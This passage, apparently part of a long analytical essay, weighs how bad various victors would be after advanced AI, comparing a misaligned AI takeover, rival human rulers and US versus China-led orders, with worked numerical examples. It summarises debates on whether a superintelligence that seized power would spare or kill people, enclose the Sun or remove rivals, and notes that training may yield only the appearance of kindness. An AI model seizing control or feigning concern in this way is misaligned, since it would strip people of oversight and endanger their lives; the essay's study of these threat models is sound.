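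A few colonies that practice torture could outweigh many decent ones. Suppose a unit of resources used well is worth 1 and a unit used for torture is worth −100, because the suffering is so intense. If 99% of resources go to good uses and 1% to torture, the total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than an empty universe. If a unit used for torture is worth only −1, the total is 0.98. The objection therefore depends heavily on how much happiness someone thinks it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering.

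There is some evidence that a few people would want such colonies. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people that asked about eternal punishment. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish evildoers with extreme suffering forever, chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19% to 25% gave all three answers.

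Wei Dai suggested that belief in eternal punishment was a specifically Western danger, and he suspected that many of the Chinese respondents had answered carelessly. One of the survey's authors replied that random clicking was very unlikely to produce all three answers, and that the proportion stayed about the same when they included everyone who had failed the attention checks. "Forever" was the last of 11 options, so a person choosing at random would pick it about 9% of the time and would still have to meet the other two conditions. Random answers alone therefore can't easily explain the result. But agreeing with a sentence about hell in an online questionnaire is very different from creating a hell, and David Althaus, another of the survey's authors, called such surveys notoriously unreliable on abstract questions.

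A tolerant ruler can still forbid some practices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the concept of toleration includes a limit, reached when the reasons for rejecting a practice outweigh the reasons for accepting it. Liberals who defend privacy don't let parents torture their children in private, and Carlsmith thinks people shouldn't be allowed to torture digital minds on a home computer either.

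*Digital minds must be protected from torture* suggests that fully preventing such torture would take some kind of intensive monitoring, which raises problems of privacy and concentrated power. A ruler who can inspect every computer in an enclave can also find its dissidents. People there would have to trust the ruler to use that power only against torture, so the arrangement that best protects digital minds also leaves self-rule least secure.

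A ruler with alien aims might not even try. Carlsmith thinks deciding which differences to tolerate probably requires some specifically human values. An AI that respected boundaries but didn't care about suffering could regard a torture chamber in a human colony as the colony's own business. But such an AI would use most of space itself, which would leave human sadists much less room. A universe of paperclips is slightly better than one humans have divided into self-governing colonies, under the weights that gave −0.01 above.

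### When tolerance stops being useful

A rival may be behaving well today because it has to. The Stanford entry describes one kind of toleration, "coexistence", in which groups of roughly equal power leave each other alone because fighting would leave them worse off. Its example is the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, which ended a religious war in Germany. Once one group becomes much stronger, it may no longer see a reason to be tolerant. A decisive strategic advantage is the most extreme form of this shift in power.

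The entry contrasts this with "permission", in which a dominant authority lets a minority live by its own beliefs as long as the minority accepts its lower position. The authority may do so on principle or because persecution would do it more harm than good, but only tolerance based on principle gives a victor a reason to continue after the danger has passed. The Edict of Nantes gave French Protestants limited rights in 1598, and Louis XIV revoked it in 1685, when he thought he no longer needed it. Under the more demanding "respect" conception, people recognize each other as political equals. *Between Domination and Justice* describes both attitudes in modern Europe, where some people would tolerate mosques only within a framework set by Christian majorities, and others consider a suitable place of worship a basic right.

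The best evidence of whether a government is tolerant on principle is how it treats people who can't retaliate. China's tolerance seems to come with strict conditions. A commenter under *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* observed that the state punishes separatism severely but often rewards minorities who conform, for instance with extra points on the university entrance exam. Foreigners who came under Chinese rule might reasonably expect similar terms.

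Some intolerance also serves only to keep rulers in power. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* reasons that rulers need to be harsh only if they are afraid of losing power. If everyone knew that AI had made rebellion impossible, and small drones could stop any serious violence, the party might have little reason to police speech. The post doesn't rely on this argument, because authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when they were secure, and speech that can't change anything may not be worth much. Still, the argument means that rulers' present behavior is an unreliable guide to how they would act after victory, because victory removes the fears that make some rulers behave well and others behave badly.

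Carlsmith is still reluctant to dismiss the practical benefits of tolerance, because there may be crucial stages on the way to advanced AI when people and AI systems have comparable power. Such a stage would also be the time to build protections that don't depend on the eventual winner's goodwill.

### A tolerant AI

An AI that wanted paperclips could still be tolerant and refuse to take what belongs to others. Carlsmith emphasizes that he isn't predicting this, and his paperclip lovers are human. Yudkowsky thinks niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and won't arise in AI by default in any form people would like. One plausible reason is that cooperation has often benefited people throughout history, which helps explain why they came to value it for its own sake, and an AI's training need not reward it in the same way. Developers can deliberately try to train AI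 to be nice, but as Carlsmith warned Patel, what a model has been trained to say is weak evidence of how it would choose.

A tolerant AI would need to know what belongs to whom, which people have never settled. Tolerance may therefore be a harder target than it seems, even though it doesn't require the whole of human values, such as caring about boredom or friendship. Carlsmith asks whether wild animals have a right to their territory, and whether one may tax rich paperclip makers to help poor lovers of staples. He doesn't claim that the ethics of boundaries is natural enough for many kinds of agents to arrive at it on their own. Requiring consent might not protect people either, because a superintelligence that never stole anything might be persuasive enough to get every owner to agree to sell it the Earth.

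A further difficulty is that tolerant AI systems are the least likely to take over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of misaligned AI systems are tolerant, and that 2% of the tolerant ones and 50% of the intolerant ones would seize the world if they could. Then 0.6% of all misaligned systems would be tolerant ones that seize power and 35% would be intolerant ones that do, so fewer than 2% of the systems that took over would be tolerant. Training for tolerance therefore does more to prevent a takeover than to make one bearable. The main exception would be an AI that seized control only to protect itself and otherwise left people alone.

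The same reasoning counts against a human faction that takes power by force. It counts much less against a foreign state that gets ahead by building better AI, because a state can do that without violating anyone's rights. Such a state therefore has an advantage over a misaligned AI even apart from sharing human aims. But people can be savagely intolerant too. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* classifies fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive should prefer a tolerant AI to a victor like those responsible for these atrocities, even if the victor has more human tastes.

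Carlsmith goes further and questions whether different aims justify denying AI systems any influence. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that programmers who could impose their own values on the future should instead give all of humanity a say, for reasons such as fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith thinks those reasons would plausibly extend to AI systems that already share the world with people and whose interests matter morally. The argument for excluding them because their values would make the future worse would also exclude many humans and, taken to its extreme, everyone except the programmers.

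## Abundance and the generosity of a victor with no rivals

A tolerant victor lets people keep what they have, but that may not be much once machines do all the paid work. Whether people live well could then depend on what the victor gives them. One hopeful argument is that an AI-driven boom would make the victor so rich that a comfortable life for everyone on Earth would cost almost nothing, so even a ruler who cared only slightly about other people would pay for it.

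In the 2024 80,000 Hours podcast *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the interviewer Rob Wiblin guessed that sharing out 1% of the world's output might let everyone live in luxury, and that whoever held power might agree to it because it would be "trivially cheap". His guest Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, provided the economic analysis.

### The size of the boom

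A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a human body on about 100. Shulman supposes that computers and robots will eventually be at least that efficient. The number of human workers would then stop limiting growth, because machines could build more machines until they ran short of energy or ways to shed heat.

About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% or 10% of it would provide roughly a megawatt for each person, enough to run 50,000 AI minds as efficient as a brain, or 10,000 human-sized robots. If each mind worked around the clock at $100 an hour, it would do about $876,000 worth of work a year, and all 50,000 would do about $44 billion worth. Shulman rounds this up to more than $50 billion per person.

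People now use an average of about 2,500 watts each, counting all fuel and electricity. Giving each of 8 billion people a megawatt, about 400 times as much, would take 8 × 10^15 watts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so the gift would take about 2 parts in 100 billion of its output. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $3.50.

People couldn't use all of this energy on the ground. If the ruler collected it in space and beamed it down, the waste heat would be about 16 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface, roughly four times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Shulman expects this kind of limit to push industry off the planet. Computers in orbit could still send back useful results, such as designs for new drugs.

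Many economists think bottlenecks would keep growth far below what Shulman describes, but the argument about generosity needs much less growth. If world output rose only a hundredfold, a ruler could give everyone today's average income with 1% of it.

Shulman isn't worried about poverty in democracies. Governments already redistribute a large share of output, so if they kept the same share while output grew a thousandfold, people would be hundreds of times richer. He expects the share to rise. High taxes on wages and investment discourage people from working and investing, but auctioning natural resources has very little of that effect. If a voter could earn $500,000 a year from work and receive $100 million a year from those auctions, he expects voters would favor the auctions by a wide margin.

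### Two ways to value the gift

Health, family life and interesting company are satiable wants, meaning that a modest amount of resources satisfies them almost fully. Suppose a person's satisfaction is *x*/(*x* + 2,500), where *x* is the number of watts they can use. At today's average of 2,500 watts, they are half satisfied. At a megawatt they are 99.75% satisfied, and a million times more power would add only a quarter of a percentage point.

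On a scope-sensitive view, the same gift is worth about 2 parts in 100 billion of what people could have done with the Sun alone. Even if the ruler shared out 1% of the Sun's output equally, giving each person about 24 times as much energy as all of humanity uses now, the gift would score only 0.01, because nearly all the value depends on what the ruler does with the other 99%.

Most people probably care about both satiable and scope-sensitive values. Suppose someone gives the satiable ones a weight of *w* and the scope-sensitive ones 1 − *w*, and the victor makes the gift and uses everything else in a way worth *s*. The future is then worth about *w* + (1 − *w*)*s*. The table compares a rival ruler (*s* = 0.5) with a misaligned AI (*s* = 0), assuming both make the gift.

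| Weight on satiable values | Rival ruler | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Someone whose values are mostly satiable has little reason to prefer one generous victor to another, and should mainly ask whether the victor would actually be generous. For someone with scope-sensitive values, generosity to people now alive makes almost no difference, and the comparison depends on how closely the victor's aims resemble their own.

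Satisfying even satiable values may take more than a single gift, because people have children. If total power stayed fixed while the population grew by 2% a year, each person's share would fall from a megawatt to today's average in about 300 years. The ruler would have to keep increasing the gift or limit how many children people had, and a limit would deny many people something they want very much.

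### Rulers who don't need their subjects

Shulman is much less confident about dictatorships. He points to oil, which can make a government rich without much help from most of its citizens. Norway and Alaska share their oil revenue fairly widely, but in some other countries a narrow elite steals most of it.

Today's dictators still need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and police, which gives them practical reasons not to treat too many people too badly. Once machines do these jobs, those reasons disappear. Shulman thinks that whether rulers refrain even from murder and torture would then depend more on their intentions and, to some extent, on foreign pressure.

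He also hopes that people could emigrate. A nasty regime wouldn't necessarily lose much by letting them go, and other countries would be extremely rich. But emigration and foreign pressure both require other countries that the victor doesn't control. So although a ruler with no rivals has the most to share, that ruler's subjects have the least protection if the ruler decides not to share it.

Another protection, Wiblin suggested, is that rulers might keep the rule of law for their own safety. Shulman agreed, and added that designers could make robot police answer to a parliament or a politburo instead of one person. This might protect the politburo's members from each other. It would protect everyone else only if the rules covered them too, and the politburo would no longer need anything from them.

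### Whether security ends repression

Generosity that requires little sacrifice might also extend to freedom, if Oscar Delaney is right in *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* that a regime nobody can overthrow has less reason to police speech. He predicts only that people might have somewhat more personal freedom than in China today, because he thinks entrenched authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control, though he gives no examples of this.

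This history is weaker evidence than it seems. Past dictators had generals, heirs, foreign enemies or crowds to worry about, so none of them shows what a ruler would do in complete safety. But AI would also make repression cheaper. A government that wants to read everyone's messages today has to pay and trust many censors. If machines could do this for almost nothing, a ruler might use them merely because he disliked jokes about himself. When a ruler gives up very little by allowing freedom or by repressing people, even a weak preference can decide between them.

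People within a secure regime can still be insecure. Delaney expects power in China to stay with one or a few leaders. Even if the public posed no threat to them, they might have a great deal to fear from one another, and so have a reason to keep watching colleagues, their staff and their families.

Repression may also continue because officials compete to look loyal. In the second part of his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman imagined a ruling party that scores people's loyalty and uses AI to maximize the scores. Its later leaders could sincerely believe whatever the party line required. He contrasted this with Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it was terrible and wouldn't use violence to hold the country together. A party that screened out people like Gorbachev would be less likely to become milder, however safe it was.

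Delaney's argument is convincing about repression that comes from fear, but nobody knows how much repression does. Rulers who censor people because they think censorship is right would have no reason to stop.

### Motives that low prices don't remove

Some rulers enjoy being obeyed. Such a ruler could feed their subjects with a tiny part of the Sun's output, but would have to give up being obeyed to free them. The argument from abundance overlooks this difference because it is based on the assumption that a ruler needs only resources to be kind.

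A ruler who seeks status by being far richer than everyone else can still give generously. Someone who controlled the Sun's output and gave everybody a megawatt would still have hundreds of quintillions of times as much energy as any other person. But equal rights would end status that depends on other people bowing and asking permission. So the desire for status threatens people's freedom much more than their standard of living.

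Fear could produce the same result. A citizen who commanded 50,000 expert minds could use them to write software, run a company or plan an uprising. A cautious ruler would therefore hand out the medicine and housing they produced but keep control of the minds. Subjects could then be enormously rich by today's standards but unable to do anything the ruler disliked.

A ruler could take revenge as easily as show kindness, and would have the resources to punish old enemies, or a whole people, for as long as the stars lasted. In the survey on eternal punishment by Althaus and his colleagues, a quarter of the Chinese respondents who passed the quality checks believed that at least 10% of people deserve unbearable pain forever. A ruler who really wanted this would need far fewer resources to carry it out than to give everyone a megawatt.

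Other rulers might object to welfare on principle. If they believe that unearned income makes people lazy or wicked, they will still oppose welfare when it becomes cheaper. Joseph Chu, commenting on Delaney's post, argued by contrast that the Chinese government is more likely to share the benefits of AI widely because its ruling party is at least nominally communist. Under Western capitalism, he argued, people might live on a basic income that the owners of AI companies could withdraw. He conceded that the party might keep the benefits for itself.

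Delaney reports that charitable giving is 0.03% of GDP in China, the lowest of 24 major countries, compared with 1.44% in the United States. He doesn't put much weight on these figures, and Chu attributes China's low figure partly to scandals involving the Red Cross. Even 0.03% of the Sun's output would be about 14 million times the megawatt gift. Almost any ordinary level of generosity would be enough, so the danger comes from rulers who don't want their subjects to be well off or free.

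### Whether an AI would leave people a small share

Sparing people would take about as little from a misaligned AI as from a human ruler. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky objects that being able to spare people easily doesn't give an AI a reason to do it. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

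The comparison is a little unfair. Any of 8 billion people could ask Arnault for $77, and paying them all would cost over $600 billion, more than three times what he has. An AI might face far fewer claims on its wealth. But Yudkowsky is right that it would need some reason to give anything away.

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. It could burn the Earth's living matter as fuel. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its energy, the Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to remove people who might build a rival superintelligence. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses survive because some people like them, and he doesn't think anyone knows how to make an AI like people in that way.

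In reply, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, and that keeping the Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thought people would spend much more than that on many things, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. So even a very slight preference for or against human survival would matter more to the AI than the resources. Another commenter added that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the people themselves, so stopping anyone from building a competitor would take few resources.

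Christiano and Soares continued the argument under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), where they discussed whether an AI would have even a slight preference for sparing people. Christiano pointed out that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, care at least a little about what powerless creatures want. Soares restated this as an argument about odds, in which someone who has seen one intelligent species care this way might start at 50% for the next kind of mind and find reasons to go down to 10%, but not to 0.1%.

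Soares doubted that people care about weak creatures in the way the argument requires. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if he could use the $5 to help them become creatures that understand friendship. Another commenter would have spent a large fraction of their resources to end factory farming, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. An AI that felt this way about people might replace them with something it liked better. Christiano answered that people who want to help someone normally find out whether that person likes the plan, and try something else if not.

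Christiano's premise about how much an AI would give up by being generous holds for one that has already won and is in no hurry. An impatient AI that valued each year's gains 10% less than the previous year's would lose about 0.9% of everything it hoped to get if it delayed by a month. That is about 400 million times what it would give up by providing everyone with a megawatt. An AI with rivals would also have more to lose. Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for people to die out after a takeover, because a lead of a few days could win one system a much larger share.

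People's resistance might also affect how many die. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, includes the possibility that industrial growth kills people because sparing them would take more resources than the AI is willing to give up. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), thinks people are unlikely to die so passively because they would fight back, and he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Christiano thought resistance would be little obstacle to a very powerful AI, but that a weaker one might kill a great many people because it couldn't be sure of controlling them.

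The evidence about a victor's motives is weaker than the evidence about how much of its resources generosity would take. Humans are a single example, and training that rewards an AI for seeming kind might give it slight concern for people or only the appearance of concern. A takeover is strong evidence that the AI isn't tolerant, but the AI could easily still have slight concern, because a willingness to spend only a billionth of its resources on people would hardly hold it back from taking over.

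Soares believes that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. This is probably too strong if the AI only has to respect what existing people say they want, which takes much less than a full set of human values. But the AI would still need to keep caring whether people survived, rather than ignore them, because in a solar system full of its machines it would have to leave the Earth its sunlight and keep the planet from overheating.

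An AI that cared slightly about people could also have a slight desire to harm them. One commenter asked why an AI with a tiny wish to protect weak creatures shouldn't have an equally tiny wish to watch its enemies suffer. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about people in ways that conflicted with their own wishes. He disputed only the claim that it would be indifferent enough to kill them for their atoms.

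Christiano and Soares disagreed less than the argument suggests. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, though he expected this to produce an imitation of humanity, which he counted as death. He didn't rule out a small human future on a converted asteroid or in an alien zoo, but said it mattered little compared with losing the rest of the universe. A commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes an outcome in which people live well, perhaps because AI systems care slightly about their welfare, but permanently lose nearly all of the universe. This outcome is good if judged by whether people survive, and very bad if judged by how much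 of the universe they keep.

For someone with satiable values, the choice between a human ruler and an AI depends on how likely each is to be generous and what happens if it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that receiving the gift is worth 1 and death is worth 0. If an AI has a 50% chance of making the gift and otherwise kills everyone, *a* is 0.5. If a rival ruler has a 95% chance of making it and a 5% chance of keeping people alive in misery worth −10, *r* is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, slightly lower than *a*. If the ruler's failures were only as bad as death, *r* would be 0.95.

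## Whether a Chinese-led order would be worth less than an American-led one

How generous or tolerant a victor would be depends on who it is, and most people who argue about the AI race have the United States and China in mind. In April 2025, Tomás B., a citizen of neither, asked why so many of them assume that American control would be better. He granted for the sake of argument that AGI would serve the national interest of whichever great power built it, though he thought this view was probably wrongheaded. He also wondered what it would mean for an AGI to be aligned with the American Constitution, or with "Marxism with Chinese characteristics". If the intelligence of the people in charge mattered, he thought China was well ahead.

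Dea L complained in reply that people who call Chinese control worse rarely say whom it would be worse for. An American has a vote and constitutional rights in the United States that a Kenyan doesn't. Another commenter slightly favored America overall and was fairly sure that Americans would be better off if it won, but struggled to imagine a good outcome for the rest of the world under either country's current leaders.

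Someone on neither side needs a scale that doesn't use either order as its reference point. One such scale values an excellent future at 1 and an empty universe at 0. For someone on America's side, *r* is the expected value of the Chinese-led order on this scale divided by that of the American-led one, provided the American-led order is better than an empty universe.

### A chance to change course

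The usual argument for preferring an American-led order is about America's institutions more than its leaders. In a comment on Tomás B.'s post, Erich Grunewald wrote that voters, courts, a free press and non-profit groups could push an American AGI project towards responsible decisions, or stop someone who tried to use an early AGI to concentrate power. The CCP doesn't have total control of China, but it has far more control than any Western government has over its own country. Grunewald also expected the world to learn less about accidents and reckless decisions in a Chinese project, and cited the party's suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19. Someone else replied that the leading laboratories publish little wherever they are.

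Another commenter put more weight on elections. They argued that AI might transform ordinary people's economic position within a few years, and that American politics would probably shift just as quickly in response. The United States would get a couple of chances to change direction before anyone locked in the long-run future, while China might get none.

This argument depends on how much time passes between the first AI that can replace most workers and lock-in. Ten years would include two or three US presidential elections, but eighteen months would have less than a 40% chance of including even one.

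China has also changed course without elections. A commenter on *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* objected that the post treats the party's present values as permanent, even though the worldview of China's leaders has changed massively several times in the last century. Delaney replied that rulers could use a superintelligence to keep their values fixed unless they deliberately chose to stay open to new ones.

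One participant in the thread under Tomás B.'s question said that the Chinese masses are supposed to correct their system by forcing the party back on track, as American voters do by removing an unpopular leader. The participant compared this to the old belief that an oppressive emperor lost the mandate of heaven and that revolt against him was justified. But this works only while rulers have reason to fear unrest, and automated police would remove that reason. Elections are more robust because they are a routine way to remove a government, though they still depend on soldiers or machines obeying the result.

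### Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong

China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the north-western region of Xinjiang, is the most common moral objection to Chinese leadership. A participant in the 2025 thread thought the police state there was larger in scale and more intense than anything the United States had done to its own citizens. The participant saw this and the repression of Tibet and Hong Kong as bad signs in a government that might direct the future of civilization. A defender of America in the same thread acknowledged that slaves had built the White House, so the comparison is more convincing for recent decades than for all of American history.

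Delaney considers this persecution small compared with the long-run total, but it is also evidence about the government's character, and that evidence is just as relevant to a much larger future. A state that treats a distinct culture as a security problem while governing 1.4 billion people may do the same while governing trillions.

Hong Kong is evidence about whether China keeps its promises of self-rule. In 1984, China agreed with Britain that the city would keep its own system for fifty years after the 1997 handover. The American defender considered the later crackdown a plain violation of that treaty. Any promise of self-rule that a dominant China made to foreigners would resemble this one, except that no other country would have the power to enforce it.

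### The value that Delaney expects China to miss

Delaney, an Australian with friends in the United States and few ties to China, wrote his post partly to check whether his preference for America was selfish. He concluded that average welfare under the CCP might be fairly high, but that such a future would miss most of its potential value.

The first half of this conclusion depends partly on economics. Centrally planned economies have usually innovated more slowly than liberal ones, because no planner could process as much information as a market does. Delaney thinks a superintelligence might come close to matching a market. It would also be unlikely to repeat a blunder like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions.

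Present-day happiness figures are compatible with fairly high welfare in China. A commenter on Delaney's post cited the World Happiness Report, where people's ratings of their own lives put China 68th of 147 countries. China scored 5.92, compared with 6.04 for South Korea, 6.67 for Taiwan and 5.62 for Indonesia. Joseph Chu mentioned a 2023 Ipsos survey that ranked China first, but he backed down when someone explained that Ipsos had asked only people online, which leaves out much of the poorer half of the population.

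The second half of Delaney's conclusion comes from his view of moral progress. Over recent centuries, people have come to take more account of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. He expects the best futures to require many more such changes, some of which would seem strange to anyone alive today. New moral ideas start out unpopular, so a society makes progress only if people are free to argue for them. Delaney's impression is that most such ideas have come from the West, and he doubts that Xi Jinping Thought, China's official doctrine, is completely right about ethics. He considers pluralism useful even if there are no moral truths to discover, because a process with many participants may satisfy more people.

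How much this lowers *r* depends on what kind of value a person cares about, even if Delaney's prediction about China is held fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American-led order has a 20% chance of reaching an excellent future, a Chinese-led one has a 5% chance, and each otherwise reaches a pretty good one. If an excellent future is worth 1, a scope-sensitive view might value the pretty good future at only 0.1. The American-led order is then worth 0.28 and the Chinese-led one about 0.15, so *r* is about 0.5. Someone with mostly satiable values might value the pretty good future at 0.9, which makes the two orders worth 0.92 and about 0.91 and raises *r* to 0.98.

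His evidence about moral progress is thin, as he admits. When a reader asked for a source for the claim that moral philosophy is stronger in the West, he said he was going by impressions. He hears about cutting-edge Chinese science much more often than Chinese philosophy, and finds Western analytic philosophy more useful. He also mentions that the Soviet Union was arguably ahead of the West in bringing women into paid work. Chu pointed to Mohism, an ancient Chinese school that judged actions by their consequences and stressed human equality about two thousand years before utilitarianism. Another reader suggested that China's pragmatism might lead it to replace meat with alternatives sooner than the United States, where meat alternatives are a political issue. Animals would then benefit from cheaper technology, whatever the outcome of the philosophical debate.

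### Taiwan and the difference between culture and regime

Delaney blames the CCP's system of government, not "Chinese values", for mainland China's shortcomings on liberalism, pluralism and openness to new moral ideas. His evidence is Taiwan, which shares China's cultural heritage but has democratic institutions, and which he judges much better than the mainland on all three. If Chinese culture produced authoritarian government, even a China that got rid of the CCP might disappoint a liberal.

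Dea L cites broader evidence from the political scientist Christian Welzel, who used the World Values Survey to compare support for personal autonomy, gender equality, free expression and democracy in 87 countries, 15 of them in Asia. Japan ranked above the United States and Britain, and well-educated East Asians supported these values at least as strongly as Westerners did. Once Welzel accounted for education, access to information and scientific output, the difference between Asia and the West was no longer statistically significant.

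Dea L takes this as a reason to doubt that AI built in the West would have better goals. It does undermine any argument based on the values of ordinary Chinese people, but it doesn't weaken the argument about institutions and may strengthen it. If the Chinese public would support roughly what other publics support at the same level of education, a system that gives them little influence loses more than it would if they agreed with their rulers.

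Taiwan's history also gives some reason for optimism about the mainland, since Taiwan had a military-run regime for about forty years before it became a democracy. However, its rulers didn't have machines that could do the work of the police and the censors. A country can follow Taiwan's path only if the public can still replace the government when it wants to.

### Whether American institutions would survive

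The case for an American-led order assumes that courts and elections would still restrain whoever controlled the AI. Several people in the 2025 thread doubted this. One argued that any group in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else in its own country, which would make checks and balances ineffective. Another said an American-built AGI might serve the administration of the day, the Constitution, the leadership of Google or OpenAI, or the general opinion of the English-language internet. These would lead to very different futures, and only some of them would be democratic.

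Some commenters trusted the companies more than the government. One noted that Sam Altman has long supported a universal basic income and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described in detail how AI could cure diseases and help poor countries develop, but conceded that this might be posturing by cynical billionaires. Others expected the government to take over the companies before it mattered whether they could be trusted, as it surely would if a private company were about to build the first nuclear weapon.

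When a reader raised democratic backsliding, Delaney agreed that the risk was very real but thought taking it was better than starting with an autocracy. That holds if an America without democracy would be no worse than China. Suppose a democratic American-led order is worth 0.5 and a Chinese-led one 0.2. If an order led by an America without democracy would also be worth 0.2, the American-led order is the better bet as long as democracy has any chance of surviving. If it would be worth 0, the American-led order is better only if democracy has a more than 40% chance of surviving. If it would be worth −1, because a cruel person took over, that chance must be more than 80%.

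Wei Dai, who leans slightly towards a Chinese-led future, doubts that the Western model of government will last long after AGI, wherever the transition starts. He expects an advanced economy to consist of many copies of one central AGI, or of many systems that share its values, because conflicting incentives create waste. If he is right, the pluralism that Delaney relies on for moral progress would disappear under American leadership too.

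For worlds in which power is concentrated in any case, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested comparing leaders by whether they want to become wiser and how they prefer to work out what to do. Delaney thought superhuman advice might be enough, though he allowed that rulers might need to be wise themselves. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence about which country's leaders would be more willing to take such advice. Delaney also linked to an essay in which Scott Alexander argues that people shouldn't care much whether a company, the American government or the CCP controls the arrival of superintelligence. Delaney disagrees because he expects these groups to differ in how likely they are to pursue moral reflection.

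### Who would get the wealth

Some people prefer a Chinese-led order because they expect China to share wealth more widely. A commenter in the 2025 thread argued that American productivity growth over the last fifty years had mostly enriched the very wealthy, and expected AGI to continue the trend. They considered fair distribution at least a hundred times more important than American-style free speech.

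The Chinese record is mixed. One reply said that Xi Jinping, China's leader, sincerely believes in parts of the socialist dream, citing his "Common Prosperity" campaign against inequality and his drives against corruption. But Xi also opposes what he calls "welfarism", generous benefits that he thinks make people lazy. He has restricted video games and boy bands, told young people that hardship builds character, and preferred to fight economic slowdowns by subsidizing strategic industries instead of helping households buy more. The reply granted that he might object less to welfare once AI made it affordable.

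Delaney guessed that the CCP would care enough about its people to support them once their work was no longer useful, but he was unsure because they would have no political power to demand it. He would be more surprised if the United States let its citizens become destitute than if China did. Americans would depend on their votes to secure this support, while Chinese citizens would have to rely on an ideology that at least claims to favor equality.

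Foreigners could not rely on either a Chinese-led or an American-led order. One American argued that people almost anywhere have relatives or compatriots in the United States who wish them well, and that no comparable group exists in China. Another participant noticed that "America First" is controversial among American intellectuals, while people he talked to in China were confused about what other kind of policy a country could have. These are impressions from a few conversations, and they concern what the public wants, whereas the poorest countries would depend on what the people in charge of the AI wanted.

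American concern for foreigners can be dangerous as well as kind. According to another comment in the thread, Americans tend to regard their values as universal truths, so an American AI might conclude that it had to confront the Taliban even if the Taliban never bothered anyone abroad. A Chinese AI might consider Confucian ideas suitable for China and leave other countries to philosophies it considered inferior. The commenter found American values much more appealing, but thought that believing them universal made it more likely that a single power would dominate the world.

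### What Chinese officials say the order is for

China's government describes its aims mostly in terms of equality between countries and access to technology. In July 2026, it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and operates outside the UN system. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organization as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and works by extensive consultation. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

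The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents the organization as a response to poorer countries' calls to close the gap in digital technology and AI. Daily News' *Xi Calls For Equitable Global AI Governance* (2026) reports that Xi asked all countries at the launch to put people at the center of AI development and make AI a driver of "shared prosperity and common security". He also announced aid for developing countries. bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026) interprets this aid as part of an attempt by China to become an alternative source of AI rules.

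In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, Xi (2026) called for an "equality-based and orderly multipolar world", one with several centers of power. He told Asia-Pacific business leaders that prosperity requires security, and that security requires stability. He was speaking about peace between countries, so this was not a defense of censorship.

Chinese universities have said similar things. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) relays a report by the state news agency Xinhua, with a promise of AI "for good and for all". Fudan also republished Wu's *World AI Conference* (2026), a CGTN report on foreign guests who praised the new organization. Neither is much help in learning what Chinese scholars think when they disagree with their government.

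Taken at face value, these aims should appeal to people in poor countries with no AI industry. In a multipolar world, China would also have no decisive strategic advantage. But equality between governments does little for people whose own government mistreats them, and a norm against interference would protect that government. The statements are also weak evidence of what China would do after a victory, because a country that still needs partners has good reason to promise them equality. American promises to spread freedom are weak evidence for the same reason. Whether China seeks dominance through AI is a separate question.

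### The survey on eternal punishment

Wei Dai worries more about the harm each order would do than about the good. In a comment on *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, he treated belief in eternal punishment as a mainly Western danger.

Althaus replied with figures for each country from the survey he had run with Clare Harris and others. About 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme, never-ending punishment, compared with about 10–14% of Americans, although most people in China are atheists or agnostics. Each range covers several versions of the question, including whether the respondent would personally create a system of such punishment.

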